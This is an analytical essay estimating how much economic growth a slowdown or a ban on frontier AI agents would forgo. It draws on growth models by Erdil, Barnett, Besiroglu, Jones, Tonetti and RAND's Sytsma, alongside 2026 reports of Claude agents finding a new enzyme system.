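On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The company asked Claude to search a huge genetic database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, about 950 agents found more than 200,000 of these enzymes and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that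 infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

An expert might need weeks or months for such a search, according to Anthropic. The agents were fast largely because there were so many of them. Running 950 agents for 21 hours adds up to about 20,000 hours of work, or some ten years for one person. Nobody could have checked each step as it happened. A person using one chatbot as a tool would have had to limit the search to a far smaller part of the database.

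Lab work has confirmed much less than the announcement suggested. Anthropic's scientists showed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules, both in published data from 2022 and in their own experiment with bacteria, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. They had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules, let alone that the system can edit genes. The biologist Aaron Engelhart called the results interesting but preliminary in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The enzyme was already known, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that Anthropic claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it.

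Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had made "essentially the same finding". According to his account in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group used the same data to identify the RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later versions. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists cannot see those conversations. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

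If Mestre is right about his dates, people were already approaching this discovery, and Anthropic's agents sped it up by at most the time until he published. But he was also using Claude heavily as a tool, so his work doesn't show how quickly science would move without general models.

A later result rests on better laboratory evidence. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, describes Anthropic's search for vaults, hollow structures of unknown purpose in animal and plant cells. Claude searched 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein in simpler organisms, then helped to choose 44 genes to test. Scientists put these genes into bacteria and were able to purify the proteins from 15 of the genes. An electron microscope confirmed that seven of those proteins formed vault-like structures. Anthropic says that Claude's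 help cut purification from three days to 90 minutes, although some of its ideas led to useless experiments. The bioinformatician Yuzhen Ye credited traditional experiments as much as AI for the success. Mestre had also been using Claude to write software that models similar structures, and found this coincidence suspicious too.

Claude, a general-purpose model, can also design proteins. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models ran a design campaign with little human help. Across 15 targets, over 20 percent of their designs worked. The success rate was 90 percent for the easiest target and zero for the hardest.

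In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A checked proof shows that the formal statement is true, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the result is new and important. Even if all 722 results hold up, few would affect economic output soon.

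Under a halt on new training, scientists could keep using all these models to search databases, but Aguirre's tier 3 is meant to stop anyone from running 950 unsupervised copies of an expert-level general model. The more science comes to depend on such agents, the less we can infer from AlphaFold's record about what would be lost by banning them.

### How much of growth comes from research

The heads of AI companies often give science as the main reason to expect great benefits from AI. Sam Altman has written that AI's impact on scientific progress may "surpass everything else". However, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research is a fairly small source of growth, and that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work.

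Erdil and Barnett start with output per hour worked in the United States, which grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Total factor productivity grew by 0.8 percent a year, and research by private firms accounts for 0.2 points of that in official statistics. Public research is only about a quarter of all research spending, but its benefits spread more widely, and Erdil and Barnett use one study's estimate that it accounts for another quarter of total factor productivity growth, or 0.2 points. Private and public research together therefore account for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20 percent. Roughly half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge.

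On these figures, an AI that doubled research's contribution would raise growth from 1.9 to 2.3 percent. Reaching 6 percent through research alone would require an elevenfold increase in that contribution. For comparison, AlphaFold's users published 2.5 percent more papers.

The split between research and capital is open to question, because firms invest partly in response to new technology. In the textbook production function with α at a third, each point of growth in total factor productivity adds 1.5 points to growth in output per worker once firms have built the extra capital it makes worthwhile. Research's contribution then rises from 0.4 points to 0.6, nearly a third of the total. Research may also have larger spillovers than the statistics record, since rivals, customers and later inventors use ideas they didn't pay for. If research caused all the growth in total factor productivity,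 it would account for 1.2 of the 1.9 points.

Erdil and Barnett anticipate the point about spillovers. They think too many other factors affect productivity across countries and periods for research to explain most of the variation. Even if research explained all of it, they calculate that a 1 percent increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3 percent, compared with about 0.6 percent for the same increase in labour. Automating labour in general would therefore still be worth more. This supports their ranking of general automation above research automation better than it supports the 20 percent figure.

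They accept that a technology that automated all research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to growth each year, which could be enough to raise growth to several times its usual rate. But they doubt that any narrow system could automate all research. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists perform need only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. The rest involve handling samples, running equipment or directing long studies. An AI that could do all of these tasks could also do most other jobs, so firms would use it throughout the economy before it had automated science.

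The events of 2026 partly support them. AI has progressed faster on reasoning tasks than on physical ones, and agents now plan searches and analyse data that would have taken a specialist months. Anthropic said human scientists still carry out all its experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, although Anthropic's chief executive did not rule out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment later.

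AI research itself may be an exception, since it needs no wet lab and better AI could speed up further AI research. Erdil and Barnett reply that it needs experiments on scarce computer chips as well as ideas. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If ideas and computing power were equally important and had the same elasticity, an unlimited supply of ideas on a fixed stock of chips would raise research output only about fivefold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and a figure of 1 or more would remove the limit. A frontier slowdown would restrict this research, so anyone who expects AI research to speed itself up will estimate much larger losses from a slowdown.

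### Health that GDP leaves out

GDP also misses much of the value of medicine, because it counts spending on treatment and the output of patients who return to work, but not the value of the extra years of life. If a cheap pill replaced years of expensive cancer care, GDP could fall. William Nordhaus estimated in *The Health of Nations* that longer lives in the twentieth-century United States were worth about as much as all the measured growth in other goods and services. On that evidence, narrow AI that improved medicine could be worth far more than its contribution to GDP.

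Counting health doesn't necessarily raise the retained share, because the unrestricted economy would have better medicine too. Suppose AI adds 10 to output under a slowdown and 50 without one, so the retained share is 20 percent. If AI also brings health gains worth 30 in either case, the share rises to 50 percent (40 out of 80). But if unrestricted general AI would bring health gains worth 150, and the slowdown gains stayed at 30, the share is still 20 percent (40 out of 200). Equal health gains are more plausible for the next several years, because clinical trials are slow and a cleverer AI can't make patients respond to a drug any sooner. Over several decades the larger gains from general AI become more plausible, because it might find many more good drug targets, and fewer drugs would then fail in Phase II.

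## Growth when AI can do all work, and what bottlenecks do to it

Erdil and Barnett expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work. The most dramatic growth forecasts go further and assume that AI, with robots for physical work, can do everything people now do for pay. These forecasts supply F, output with no restriction, in the formula for the retained share. Economists who doubt them mostly accept the mathematics but disagree about how long some tasks will remain unautomated and how much those tasks would hold back the rest of the economy.

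### Why full automation could bring explosive growth

In the textbook production function, capital alone can't sustain growth, because investors can add more machines but not more workers, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is at most 1 today. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, starts from this limit.

If a machine can do anything a worker can, the simplest formula in their survey becomes

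Y = A × K + B × L

where K is the number of machines, L the number of people, and A and B how much each machine and each person produces. (A here is the productivity of machines alone, unlike the A in the textbook formula.) Machines now add to the workforce, so twice as many machines produce twice as much. Trammell and Korinek describe A as how many machines a machine can build per year. If a machine turns out goods worth one and a half times its own cost in a year, and its owners put a fifth of those goods into building more machines, the stock grows by 30 percent a year, before wear and tear. Nobody has to invent anything for this to continue. The share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero as machines come to produce nearly everything, though wages themselves may rise or fall.

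Whether growth gets that high depends on what an artificial worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a model in which investment can buy both AI workers and ordinary capital, and technology does not improve. With 20 percent of output saved, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI that does one person's work costs no more than about $15,000. They estimate that it would cost $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second.

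That leaves no margin for error. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second, which is also within the range Erdil and Besiroglu cite, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. They concede that explosive growth would then look unlikely at 2023 prices, but the price of computing halves roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate $150,000 would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years. Robots would add to the cost, since an industrial welding robot alone costs around $100,000. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force, so AI workers could not outnumber human ones without many more chips.

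An AI that can do all work can also do research, which improves technology. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from earlier work that doubling research effort raises total factor productivity by about a quarter in the long run. In an economy where investment can multiply every input, doubling them all doubles output directly and also doubles research effort, so output grows to about two and a half times its previous level. The larger economy can then double its inputs again in less time, so the growth rate keeps rising.

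The argument holds even with some diminishing returns. If land or another fixed input meant that doubling machines raised output by only 60 percent, the 25 percent gain from research would bring the total back to a doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that for the argument to hold, the exponent on the inputs that investment can multiply must exceed 0.68. They think the exponent is well above that in real economies, though they admit that nobody knows what it would be once machines did the work and something else became scarce.

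Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of output. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if machines took over the rest, land's fixed supply and 5 percent share of output would keep growth from accelerating indefinitely, but the steady growth rate would still be more than ten times higher than before. Under their formula, the recent US productivity growth rate of 0.8 percent a year supports output growth of 1.2 percent when capital's share of income is a third, and 16 percent when it is 95 percent. A 16 percent rate falls short of explosive growth but is several times what any rich country has achieved.

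They are more doubtful about automating research alone, which could speed up growth or leave it limited by the other inputs research needs. Their survey therefore supports Erdil and Barnett's view that automating production matters more than automating research.

None of these models shows that AI will be able to do all work, or when. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources and slow progress on physical tasks, and judge most of them unlikely to block explosive growth on their own. But they give the objections considerable weight together, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at "about even".

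### The road to full automation, and a comparison with electricity

Most of these models begin when AI can do everything. *GATE* (2025), a simulation from Epoch AI, covers the years before that. Investment goes into chips and better algorithms, and *GATE* combines these into one quantity, effective compute, which determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each of them. Those workers produce output alongside people and ordinary capital, and part of the output is reinvested in chips and research. This automates more tasks and raises output further, so growth can speed up well before AI can do every task.

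*GATE* is closer to a calculator than to a forecast, because users choose how much computing full automation would take, how easily one task can replace another, and how quickly firms can add capital. Some of its simplifications raise growth and others lower it. A single planner who looks ahead to the whole future makes the investment decisions, which probably means more spending on AI than cautious investors would choose, unless the user switches on an option for uncertainty. The model also leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI, which lowers growth.

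*GATE* distinguishes computing power that trains models from computing power that runs them. Roughly, larger training runs extend the range of tasks that AI can do, and more computing power for running existing models increases how much of those tasks it does. A halt on frontier training would stop most of the first kind of progress without affecting the second.

Matthew Barnett has drawn a political conclusion from growth models like these. People who want to pause AI often say they favour technology in general and make a single exception. He replies that if AI can replace human labour, it will soon account for nearly all innovation and improvement in living standards, so proposing to pause it today is "like proposing to pause electricity in 1880". Halting electricity would have held back most other technologies.

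A reader objected that growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year if AI's basic intelligence stopped at its 2027 level, because engineers would go on adapting it to robots. Barnett was very sceptical. He pointed out that most plans for a pause would limit the supply of chips, and that robots need chips too, partly because developers train them in simulation. They disagreed about how much work AI could learn to do after its basic intelligence stopped improving, which the growth models take as given.

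Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could delay AI's effect on growth but is unlikely to hold it off for several decades, because the gains from breaking the rules would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machines from being exported, but smugglers defeated both bans.

### Electricity did not raise the growth rate

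Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, draws a different lesson from the history of electricity. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he points out that Thomas Edison was beginning his experiments with electric light in the 1870s and that electrification had transformed factories and cities fifty years later. Antibiotics, aeroplanes, computers and the internet followed, yet US income per person grew by about 2 percent a year throughout. Those inventions may have kept growth from falling below 2 percent, so pausing electricity could still have greatly reduced incomes. But that would have been a loss of ordinary growth, and Barnett's argument needs AI to raise growth above its usual rate, which electricity never did.

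Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains steady 2 percent growth by weak links, which are tasks that nobody can speed up and that hold back everything that depends on them. He notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, and nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks it quite possible that AI will raise the growth rate, but large gains require automating "the vast majority of the weak links", which takes time.

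The share of income paid to computers fits this account. As computing became cheaper, firms bought vastly more of it, and if it could easily have replaced other inputs, its share of total income should have risen. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income paid to computers peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to about 3 percent, because other things have become the constraint. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay about Jones and Tonetti's work, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to whether they take such bottlenecks seriously.

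### An economy of ten tasks

In a simple example of bottlenecks, an economy has ten equally important tasks and 100 workers, with ten on each task. Each task's output is 1, and so is total output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the task outputs, which is one divided by the average of one over each task's output. If a task's output doubles, its term in that average falls from 1 to 1/2, and if its output becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero.

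AI then makes five of the tasks free and unlimited. Five entries in the average are now zero and the other five are still 1, so the average is 0.5 and total output is 2.

The result depends on what happens to the 50 workers who used to do those tasks. If they stop working, output stays at 2. If they move to the five remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 20 workers and produces 2, so the average falls to 0.25 and output rises to 4. In general, when AI takes over a share f of the tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f) if the displaced workers stop working, and by a factor of 1/(1 − f)² if they move to the remaining tasks.

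| Share of tasks AI does | Output if freed workers stop working | Output if freed workers move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |

Most of the gain comes from the last tasks to be automated. When freed workers move to the remaining tasks, automating the first five tasks adds 3 to output and automating the next four adds 96. The first task adds 0.23 and the ninth adds 75. Even if freed workers stop working, the ninth task accounts for more than half of the gain from all nine.

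Erdil and Besiroglu use the same set-up, with people still doing a tenth of tasks, to argue that growth could be explosive even without full automation. At 30 percent growth a year, output would increase a hundredfold in about 17 and a half years. If the same increase took 48 years, growth would average about 10 percent a year, and they concede that long delays are possible.

The assumptions are generous to AI in some ways. AI needs no chips, energy or land, and every worker is equally good at every task, so an accountant can immediately become a nurse. The example also assumes that all ten tasks are essential, that there are no new tasks, and that there is no research that might speed up as AI takes it over. Changing any of these assumptions, or the elasticity, could change the numbers a great deal. With an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks raises output only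 27-fold if workers move and 2.7-fold if they don't.

Unlimited output also makes it impossible to calculate a retained share, because automating all ten tasks would give infinite output. If AI instead does 100 times as much of each automated task as people did, full automation raises output a hundredfold. When AI does half of the tasks and the freed workers move to the others, output rises to 3.9 times its original level, and the gain is about 3 percent of the gain from full automation. When AI does 90 percent of the tasks, output rises to 53 times its original level, and the retained share is a little over half. If the freed workers don't move, the retained shares are 1 percent and 8 percent.

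These figures suggest that a ban that leaves people doing a tenth of the work may cost much less than one that leaves them doing half. In both cases, people who lose their tasks need to be able to move to other tasks.

### What the calibrated models predict

Jones and Tonetti fitted a weak-links model to 70 years of American data and used it to estimate the one-time gain from large but partial automation. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. If AI did everything that software does now, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, GDP would rise by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with their preferred figure of 0.3. Automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 18 percent.

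The gain is 18 percent only if the rest of the economy stays as it is, but many people who now do cognitive work would look for other jobs. In an economy like the one with ten tasks, where labour does everything, the gain would rise from under 20 percent to nearly 80 percent if they could move. This is still a one-off gain, and spread over 20 years it would add about 3 percentage points to annual growth.

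Jones and Tonetti's main model projects the economy forward. Research produces ideas, which make machines better at each task. Firms switch a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper, and the larger output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern for American business, where machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

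If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises very slowly, reaching 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be if growth stayed at its present rate. Jones and Tonetti also compared a case where machines can never do 3 percent of tasks with one where they eventually do all of them. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so on this view, whether full automation is possible makes little difference for a long time.

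In the model, if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless people must always do some essential tasks, income becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes anything real. Jones summarized this in slides for his essay by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly!"

In the model, growth settles at a steady rate if a single number is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. That number combines how much research yields with how strongly better machines feed back into output. Jones and Tonetti calculate 0.95 for ordinary business and 2.06 for the computer industry. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but the economy takes so long to get there that the effect is small in this century. At 0.90, the eventual rate would be 9 percent. The pessimistic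 case is close enough to 1 that modest errors in the data could completely change its long-run growth.

Those data are unusually rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually proceeded at half that pace, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

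### Where the two sides disagree

The explosive-growth and slow-growth models use nearly the same estimate of how quickly research gets harder, and both predict explosive growth once machines can do every task. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution between tasks and how quickly machines take them over.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high to use for the elasticity between tasks. When a machine gets cheaper, firms use it more on tasks it already does and also give it new tasks. The second response makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than one task is for another. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the elasticity between tasks is 0.3 or 0.5. In the ten-task economy, the gain is 27-fold at 0.3 and a hundredfold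 at 0.5.

The speed of automation is even harder to estimate from history, because machines have taken over tasks one at a time and no past machine could learn all of them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13 percent growth by 2040, somewhat higher than in the March draft, but predicts at least 30 percent, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows. If AI improves at most tasks at once, the weak links could disappear within a few years of each other. Robotics is an obvious reason to doubt this. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that might resist automation for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

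The tasks that resist automation may not all limit growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, without which output can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but the economy can grow without. Producing energy, moving goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while the arts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary. Restrepo argues that once AI can in principle do all work, and computing power keeps expanding, the economy will eventually automate every bottleneck and may leave some supplementary work to people. People could then keep teaching kindergarten, for example, without holding back growth.

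But Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, doesn't predict an explosion. In his model, output grows as fast as computing power, and using AI for science speeds up technological progress without making output infinite. Computing power has grown very fast for decades, so output growth could still be far above 2 percent if investors keep paying for the expansion.

### What bottlenecks imply for a slowdown

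In the ten-task economy, a slowdown that stops AI from reaching the last tasks loses most of the gain from full automation, and more copies of existing models make up for very little of that loss. If AI already does half of the tasks at 100 times the old rate, making that rate unlimited raises output only from 3.9 to 4, while extending AI to a sixth task raises output by more than half. In *GATE*'s terms, a halt on training stops AI from learning new tasks but still lets it do more of the tasks it can already do. Once AI is plentiful, learning new tasks is worth far more.

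Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion from historical data. They calculated that if American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, while the machines kept improving at the tasks they already had, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is at least 57 percent.

A frontier slowdown would be less severe than a frozen list of tasks, since firms could still give existing models new tasks. The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with the list frozen. Still, it shows that steady improvement in existing uses can lose its effect on growth within a lifetime, which is a problem for any claim that the current backlog could sustain fast growth for several decades.

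A ban on autonomous agents creates a different bottleneck because people have to supervise the AI. Erdil and Besiroglu treat required human supervision as equivalent to tasks that AI can't do. If a quarter of tasks stayed with people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were a third, their formula gives an eightfold increase in output, and they think it quite plausible that this would rule out explosive growth. An eightfold increase over 30 years would still mean growth of about 7 percent a year, roughly what Tegmark's hopes for tool AI require. This calculation assumes that AI does the other three quarters of tasks at no cost and without checks, which is much more than today's tools can do. RAND's simulations of tools and agents examine this gap in more detail.

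Bottlenecks also reduce the growth lost to a slowdown, because they limit growth in the unrestricted economy too. If a frontier halt left AI able to do 40 percent of the tasks in the example at 100 times the old rate, and freed workers moved to the rest, output would be 2.7 times its original level. If AI would otherwise have learned to do every task, output would have reached 100 times its original level, so less than 2 percent of the gain would remain under the halt. If half of all tasks could not have been automated for decades anyway, unrestricted output would have reached only 3.9 times its original level, and about 60 percent of the gain would remain.

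In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, incomes in 2060 would be only 13 percent above trend with no restriction on AI, so a slowdown that kept the economy on trend would lose roughly that much at most. But the economy may need AI just to stay on trend, as it perhaps needed earlier inventions, and a slowdown that pushed growth below 2 percent could lose more. Most economists who forecast small gains over the next decade have a path like the slow case in mind.

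Someone who thinks weak links will hold back growth can therefore expect fairly small economic losses from a slowdown of ten or twenty years, while someone who expects AI to clear them quickly should expect larger ones. The two estimates are closer for a restriction with no end date. Jones himself warns in the slides that changes that take 30 years instead of five can still have very large effects in the end, and in his model with Tonetti those effects arrive when machines take over the last weak links.

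## RAND's model of a world with AI tools and a world with AI agents

Jones and Tonetti estimated how an economy would grow if nobody restricted AI. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma used one model for both a restricted and an unrestricted economy, so his results show almost directly what share of the growth gains a restricted economy would keep.

Sytsma compares two economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces a worker or a researcher. In Agent World, AI agents do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can run as many as their hardware allows. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of something close to a twenty-year ban on autonomous agents, not of a halt on frontier training. Sytsma describes the AI in Tool World as a variety of "narrow, specialized systems", but his equations don't depend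 on how narrow the systems are and would fit an economy of supervised frontier chatbots just as well. He treats the two worlds as extremes and expects the real economy to fall between them.

### One extra term

In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

This is the textbook production function, except that technology, A, multiplies only labour. Sytsma sets α, the weight on capital, at 0.35. The function has no separate term for AI, so AI tools can raise output only by helping researchers improve A.

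Agent World adds a term:

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ω × N))^(1−α)

Here N is the number of agents and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace. Sytsma lets ω vary from 1 to 10. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, and he allows for agents that also work about twice as fast. If 100 people work alongside 50 agents that each do the work of two people, labour in effect doubles. Output at first rises by only 57 percent because the amount of capital hasn't changed, and it doubles once firms have doubled their capital.

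The formula adds agents to people, so either can completely replace the other, and the weak links that hold back growth in Jones and Tonetti's model can't arise.

### From hardware to agents

Agents run on computing hardware, and their number depends on how much of it the economy has:

N = χ × C

where C is the stock of hardware and χ the number of agents that one unit can run. Each year the economy spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output on new hardware, while some of the old hardware wears out or becomes obsolete. The price of hardware falls by 15 percent a year, so a constant budget buys about 18 percent more each year, and a dollar buys 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. The price would stop falling once it reached 1 percent of its 2025 level, but at this rate that happens only in the 2050s, after the simulation ends.

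From a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, χ also begins to rise as hardware gets cheaper. An exponent, η, sets how strongly it responds. If η is 0.1, each unit of hardware runs about 1.4 times as many agents in 2045 as it would have at 2025 prices. If η is 1, it runs 26 times as many. Sytsma calls this self-replication and compares the upper end to an intelligence explosion, although the equations don't include agents designing better agents.

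Growth speeds up once agents do most of the work, as in the explosive-growth models, but an economy with few agents in 2025 may take most of the twenty years to reach that point.

### From researchers to ideas

Technology improves through research:

yearly increase in A = λ × R × A^φ

R is research effort, counted in human researchers, and λ is a constant that Sytsma chooses so that total factor productivity grows by 0.9 percent in 2025. He sets φ at 0.45. Because φ is below 1, a given number of researchers produces a lower rate of technology growth as A rises. When A has doubled, the rate is about two thirds of what it was, so steady growth requires a growing number of researchers.

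Human researchers make up 0.5 percent of the workforce in 2025, and their share rises by 1.8 percent a year. In Tool World, AI multiplies their effort by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9. This raises R only once because the multiplier then stays fixed, so researchers in 2045 have tools no better than those they started with.

In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus the number of agents doing research, each weighted by its productivity. The number of agents can keep growing as long as hardware does. Sytsma also lets φ shift slightly as agents take over research, because they might interfere with one another or organise themselves better than people do.

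### A thousand runs

Sytsma drew a value for each uncertain quantity from its range and computed both economies year by year from the same starting point. He repeated this 1,000 times, using a sampling method that spreads the draws across all the ranges. He also graded how well the evidence supports each value.

| Quantity | Value or range | Sytsma's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on capital, α | 0.35 | Well-established |
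| Share of output saved | 20–30% | Well-established |
| Exponent on existing ideas, φ | 0.45 | Moderately grounded |
| Yearly fall in hardware price | 15% | Moderately grounded |
| Extra research per person from AI tools | 10–90% | Weakly grounded |
| Share of output spent on hardware | 0.3–10% | Weakly grounded |
| Workers replaced by one agent, ω | 1–10 | Highly speculative |
| Researchers replaced by one agent | 1–20 | Highly speculative |
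| Agents per unit of hardware, χ | 0.00001–0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Takeoff year | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |
| Response of agent numbers to cheaper hardware, η | 0.1–1 | Pure speculation |
| Change in φ as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

Every quantity that describes the agents falls in one of the two lowest grades. The range in the last row is narrow, but a change of 0.01 there shifts the growth gap between the two worlds by nearly one percentage point near the middle of the range and by up to three at the ends. Sytsma also gives inconsistent values for some inputs. The upper limit on an agent's research productivity is 10 in the text and 20 in the table, and the yearly loss of hardware is 10 percent in one place and 15 percent in another.

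The 1,000 runs show how much the results vary if every value in these ranges is possible, but not how likely any result is, because nobody has evidence for how likely each value is.

### What the runs produced

| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

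On these figures, an economy that allowed only AI tools would keep 5 percent of the gain from AI in mean growth (0.2 of 4.0 percentage points), 7 percent of the gain in median growth, and about 1 percent of the gain in 2045 GDP.

The last figure is so low partly because a few runs with very high growth pull up the average. In some of them, Agent World's GDP is several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. A single run in which output was 1,000 times the no-AI level would add 1 to the average of all 1,000 runs. At the median growth rate of 4.6 percent, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times the size of the no-AI economy, and the retained share would be around 5 percent.

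The GDP gain in the average Agent World is also modest by the standards of explosive-growth theory. GDP is 3.7 times the no-AI level, close to the fourfold gain in the ten-task economy when AI took over half the tasks and the freed workers moved. Sytsma's agents can do every task, but for most of the period there are too few of them.

In 2 percent of runs, Tool World grew faster than Agent World, by about 0.1 percentage points a year on average. Sytsma explains that in these runs the agents were inefficient and short of hardware. Another reason may be that his equations give human researchers a boost from AI tools in Tool World but not in Agent World. A society that could use agents would presumably keep its tools as well, and would then be unlikely to grow more slowly.

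To find out which inputs mattered most, he trained a statistical model to predict the growth gap from them, then shuffled one input at a time to see how much the predictions worsened. The number of agents per unit of hardware mattered most, but the share of output spent on hardware and the agents' research productivity were also important. On average, the gap was about 0.03 percentage points wider with 1 percent more agents, and so roughly two points a year wider with twice as many.

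### The threshold in research

Sytsma then sorted the runs by agents' share of the research workforce. Where agents made up less than a quarter, Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World. Where they made up 90 percent or more, its lead in growth by 2045 was much larger, though he gives the lead as more than 15 percentage points in the introduction, at least 25 in the summary and over 30 in the results. He concludes that partial use of agents in research may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

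This threshold comes partly from measuring agents as a share of all researchers. Moving from 10 to 50 percent raises the number of agents per human researcher ninefold, from one for every nine to one for every one. Moving from 50 to 90 percent raises it ninefold again. But the top group has no upper limit on this ratio. It includes an economy with a thousand agents per human researcher as well as one with nine, so it would be surprising if that group did not grow much faster.

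The runs with the most agents in research also have efficient agents and heavy hardware spending, both of which raise output in many other ways. A regulator who kept agents out of half of all research jobs would therefore not turn one kind of economy into the other. Sytsma didn't simulate such a rule.

The timing of the gains matters more for a temporary restriction. In most runs, Agent World starts to move ahead only after 10 to 15 years. In the runs where agents dominate research, growth in total factor productivity falls below its starting rate from about 2037 because ideas have accumulated faster than researchers. It recovers only after 2042, when there are enough agents to make up for the shortfall in researchers. In this model, a ban on agents that ended in 2035 would usually have sacrificed little growth by then, although the economy might have needed time to build up agents afterwards.

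### Why tools add so little

In Tool World, AI directly raises the productivity of researchers, who are about one worker in 200. An accountant or a nurse who uses AI every day produces more only through what the researchers discover. Sytsma bases the size of the researchers' boost on findings that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 percent across a range of occupations, so he applies evidence about workers in general to researchers alone. Hardware adds nothing to output in Tool World, however much the economy spends on it.

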